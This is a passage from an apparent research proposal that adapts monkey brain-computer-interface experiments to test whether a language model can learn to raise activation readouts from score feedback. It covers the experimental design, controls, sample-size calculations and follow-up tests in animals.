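| Angle to the formality readout | 90 degrees |
| Starting difficulty | Trying to sound more formal moves the new score by less than 2 points |
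| Predictability from the text | Another model's summary of the sentence predicts both scores in a matched pair about equally well |

Baldelli and colleagues chose sentences that scored near the median on all their readouts, which left room for the scores to rise or fall. With hundreds of readouts, no sentence will score near the median on all of them. Researchers can instead subtract a sentence's first score from all its later ones, then add 50 to each result.

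The formality readout should lie inside the subspace, like the monkeys' intuitive decoder. Every readout wholly outside the subspace is then at right angles to it, so the other inside readouts should be too. The old strategy can still help with a readout at right angles, because trying to sound formal changes activity along many directions at once. The rule for starting difficulty accounts for this, much as Sadtler and colleagues used activity from earlier in the session to calculate how each candidate decoder would move the cursor.

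Predictability matters most when a model writes its own sentences, because it can predict what an obvious readout rewards. Matching directions on predictability is better than Baldelli and colleagues' method of keeping only the least predictable ones, which may be unusual in other ways.

A score that responds strongly to context will naturally drift more when the feedback is random. Matching scores on this drift would therefore remove the difference in controllability that the experiment is meant to study.

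The matching requires little computing. Once researchers have stored the activations, they can score hundreds of thousands of candidate directions by multiplying matrices, without running the model again.

### Three ways of learning

A session with frozen weights could use the formality readout for 20 turns, a new readout for 60 and the formality readout again for 20. The researchers would prompt the model to raise a score without telling it what the score measures or when the readout changes. In some sessions, they would insert the same sentence as the model's reply on every turn. In others, the model would write its own sentences.

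To test the prediction for training on reward alone, researchers can have the model write sentences and use reinforcement learning to reward high scores, with a penalty for straying from the original model. The test needs pairs of readouts with the same spread across the reference text but different spreads among the model's responses to one prompt. If the prediction is right, the readout that varies more among the responses will move further early in training. Researchers also need to track the scores of fixed sentences, which should change later and less.

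When the text is fixed, the model doesn't choose any words, so training needs another source of variation. One option is to add small random changes to the weights and keep each change in proportion to the improvement it brings. This would show whether reward can teach a model to process the same words differently.

Training on the rescaled scores with exact gradients would bias the comparison. Rescaling multiplies the projection v·h by 21.5/σ, where σ is the projection's usual spread, and gradient descent raises the score at a speed proportional to the square of that factor. If directions A and B moved equally fast when trained on the raw projection, the rescaled score for B would rise 400 times as fast as the one for A. Researchers should therefore train on the raw projection, using plain gradient descent and the same learning rate for every readout, and add a penalty that keeps the model's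 predictions on ordinary text close to the original.

The trainable layers make the sharpest predictions:

| Trainable weights | Predicted movement on fixed sentences |
|---|---|
| Only layers above the readout | None |
| Only the last feed-forward matrix below it | About the same speed inside and outside the subspace |
| Only the lowest third of the layers | Faster along directions that those layers drive strongly |
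| All | Uneven, but no direction stays still |

### What to measure

The final level is the average effect over the last ten turns with the new readout, and the learning speed is how soon the effect rises above half that level and stays there. In training, these definitions use steps instead of turns.

To find an aftereffect, researchers compare the model's control of the formality score just before and just after the new readout. With frozen weights, any aftereffect must come from the conversation, so it should disappear if they delete the 60 middle turns. After training, it can persist in a new conversation. They should also score the new readout during the last 20 turns to look for a memory trace like the one in monkeys.

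The nearest-neighbor measure that Golub and colleagues used on the monkeys will also work for measuring changes in repertoire. The comparison set is the activity on the same sentences after many different contexts. Distance is the right criterion because the proof by Mishra and colleagues rules out only exact matches.

A second measure shows whether the whole subspace has turned. Godin and Thivierge multiply the transposed basis of the old subspace by the basis of the new one and take the singular values of the product. The inverse cosines of these values are the principal angles between the subspaces, and the measure is the average of these angles. Two planes in three dimensions that meet at 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so the average is 30 degrees.

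The score may also rise because activity has shifted along all directions, not only the trained one. In their polynomial task, Kowalski and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average shift along 29 concepts that the instruction did not mention. Activity along those concepts rose as the problems got harder, which suggests that the model's control became less selective rather than weaker. Random directions have no natural sign, so their shifts would cancel in an average. With random directions, researchers should instead divide the shift along the trained direction by the root mean square shift along the other directions.

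### Controls

Baldelli and colleagues compared real feedback with random numbers, but random numbers vary more erratically from turn to turn than real scores do. Studies of people often use sham feedback taken from another person's session instead. The team considered replaying a session's own scores, but the replay would be identical to the original because the sentence is fixed and the model's responses are deterministic. They also considered using scores from another sentence, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary.

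Measuring every readout in every session solves this problem. If the prompt does not describe the readout, a session that displays scores from readout A is also a sham session for readout B, with the same sentence and realistic numbers. With 276 readouts, each would have 275 sets of sham sessions without any extra sessions being run. The spread of effects across those sets would show how large an effect can arise when the feedback is unrelated to the readout.

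The reversed objective can take two forms. Baldelli and colleagues changed the instruction from raising the score to lowering it, while Aoki and colleagues kept the instruction and displayed 100 minus the score. Combining them gives four versions of each session. Let D be the final readout when the model is told to raise the number minus the final readout when it is told to lower it. The control effect is

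E = ½(D with the true score − D with the reversed score)

If the word "high" in the instruction raises the readout by 3 points, it adds 3 to both values of D and cancels. E has the same units as the objective difference in the existing experiments.

The free-writing sessions include an outside writer to measure how far skill alone can move the score. Only two of Baldelli and colleagues' five writers were good at the task, so a new study should first test many models on other readouts and keep at least four skilled ones.

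Two more checks take little effort. First, a readout of the token vectors before the first layer cannot change while the text is fixed, so any change there indicates a programming error. Second, telling the model to think about bread should strongly raise a bread readout. If it doesn't, failures with the random directions are only weak evidence that the model can't steer along them.

### How many readouts the experiment needs

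Running the same fixed-sentence session twice gives the same result, so precision has to come from using more sentences and more readouts. This calculation covers the frozen-weight comparison, and all its inputs are assumptions:

- The average effect is 2 points larger inside the subspace than outside it (δ = 2).
- The true effect varies between readouts of the same kind with a standard deviation of 5 points (σ_r = 5).
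- The effect on one readout varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points (σ_s = 10).

With m sentences, the variance of one readout's average effect is σ_r² + σ_s²/m. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each kind needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ_r² + σ_s²/m)/δ²

readouts. With 10 sentences, this is 2 × 7.84 × 35/4, or about 138. The last column counts both kinds and all four versions of each session.

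| Sentences | Readouts of each kind | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 177 | 7,080 |
| 10 | 138 | 11,040 |
| 40 | 108 | 34,560 |

Extra sentences help little once differences between readouts account for most of the variation, so ten sentences are a reasonable compromise. The total of 11,040 sessions is far fewer than the 168,000 that Baldelli and colleagues ran with free writing. If the true difference were only 1 point, the experiment would need about 550 readouts of each kind.

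Splitting the readouts inside the subspace and those outside it evenly between high and low controllability gives four groups of 69. Both main comparisons, inside against outside and high against low, then use all 276 readouts. Testing whether controllability matters more inside the subspace than outside would take four times as many readouts to detect a difference of the same size.

The subspace may also be too small. A k-dimensional subspace can hold at most k readouts with uncorrelated scores, so 138 inside readouts plus the formality readout need at least 139 dimensions. If cross-validation finds fewer dimensions, researchers will have to spread the readouts over several models.

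The analysis should account for variation due to the choice of both sentences and readouts. Kowalski and colleagues did something similar with a two-way bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the original sentences and concepts and recalculating the result each time.

### What the results would mean

A nonsignificant difference would not refute the analogy, since the experiment might be too small. With the assumed values, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between inside and outside readouts extends about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out the 2-point gap. If the model also clearly moved both kinds of readout, the analogy would fail for this kind of learning. The first five rows of the table concern fixed text and frozen weights.

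| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| The model learns inside readouts better, even at equal controllability | The subspace itself predicts learning, as the analogy suggests |
| High controllability helps, and position makes no difference | Variance is a poor guide, and the monkeys' manifold may have mattered only because it was easier to control |
| The model learns both kinds equally well, whatever their controllability | Both explanations fail for feedback |
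| The model moves only named readouts | It cannot find a direction from scores, so the analogy remains untested |
| The model learns outside readouts with little change in repertoire | The reference text was too narrow, and those readouts were not really outside |
| A gap appears only when the model writes freely | The limit lies in what sentences can express or in how easily a writer can guess the target |
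| Gradient training removes a gap that appears with feedback | The limit came from missing information about the direction |
| A large gap remains when gradients can change the last matrix below the readout | The calculation of equal speeds is wrong or omits something important |
| Reward training follows variance in the reference text rather than variance among responses | The prediction for reward alone is wrong |

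A clear result in one model would still need to be repeated in others. Seven of the ten models in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-text test showed no control, so models that have some control may be unusual.

### Tests in animals

In simulated networks, controllability partly explained why some within-manifold decoders were easier to learn than others. To test this in a monkey, researchers need to measure controllability before the animal starts learning.

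Researchers could measure the directions in which visual feedback can push a monkey's neural activity. While the monkey uses its intuitive decoder, they would occasionally make the cursor jump a short way in a random direction and record how the monkey's neural activity changes over the next few hundred milliseconds as it corrects the error. They could then calculate the controllability, variance and starting difficulty of the decoder produced by each of the 3,628,800 ways to reorder ten factors. They would pick pairs of decoders that differ mainly in controllability and publish their predictions before the monkey tries those decoders.

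Assuming controllability explains 10% of the variance in learning, an experiment would need about 77 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the relation. Sadtler and colleagues analyzed 42 within-manifold sessions from two monkeys. The relation should also have the same sign in every animal, since the other predictors they tried gave inconsistent results between the two monkeys. A negative result would count against control through visual feedback, but the monkey might still learn by sending a different command at the start of each movement, which the cursor jumps do not measure.

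Godin and Thivierge propose two other experiments, based on their model in which the decoder learns while the connections inside the simulated circuit stay fixed. The decoder keeps a running estimate of the subspace that holds most of the neural activity and learns to turn activity in that subspace into movement. In their simulations, performance worsened when they froze the estimate, even though the rest of the decoder could still adapt.

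Their first experiment would do the same with a real interface. The decoder would keep learning after an outside-manifold perturbation, but in some sessions it would be restricted to reading the same subspace. They predict worse recovery in those sessions.

This outcome seems almost inevitable, whatever the brain does. If the decoder's subspace is rotated 45 degrees away from the activity, the decoder receives the signal at about 71% of its original strength and can compensate by amplifying it, though this also amplifies the noise. At 90 degrees it receives no signal and cannot learn unless the animal produces new patterns. It would therefore be more informative to measure whether the animal's activity moves toward the frozen subspace over several days, as it did when monkeys learned difficult decoders through long practice.

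The other experiment would vary how quickly the decoder updates its estimate of the subspace. Godin and Thivierge predict that faster updates will, up to a point, speed up recovery and make the decoder less sensitive to noise in the target signal. This prediction is riskier because an estimate that changes too quickly will follow random fluctuations, and a monkey may find it hard to learn a decoder that keeps changing.

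Both experiments must separate the animal's learning from the decoder's adaptation. Researchers can run the adapting decoder on neural activity recorded before the perturbation, when the animal could not have responded to it. Any recovery in that replay comes from the decoder alone, so only improvement beyond it is evidence that the brain has learned.
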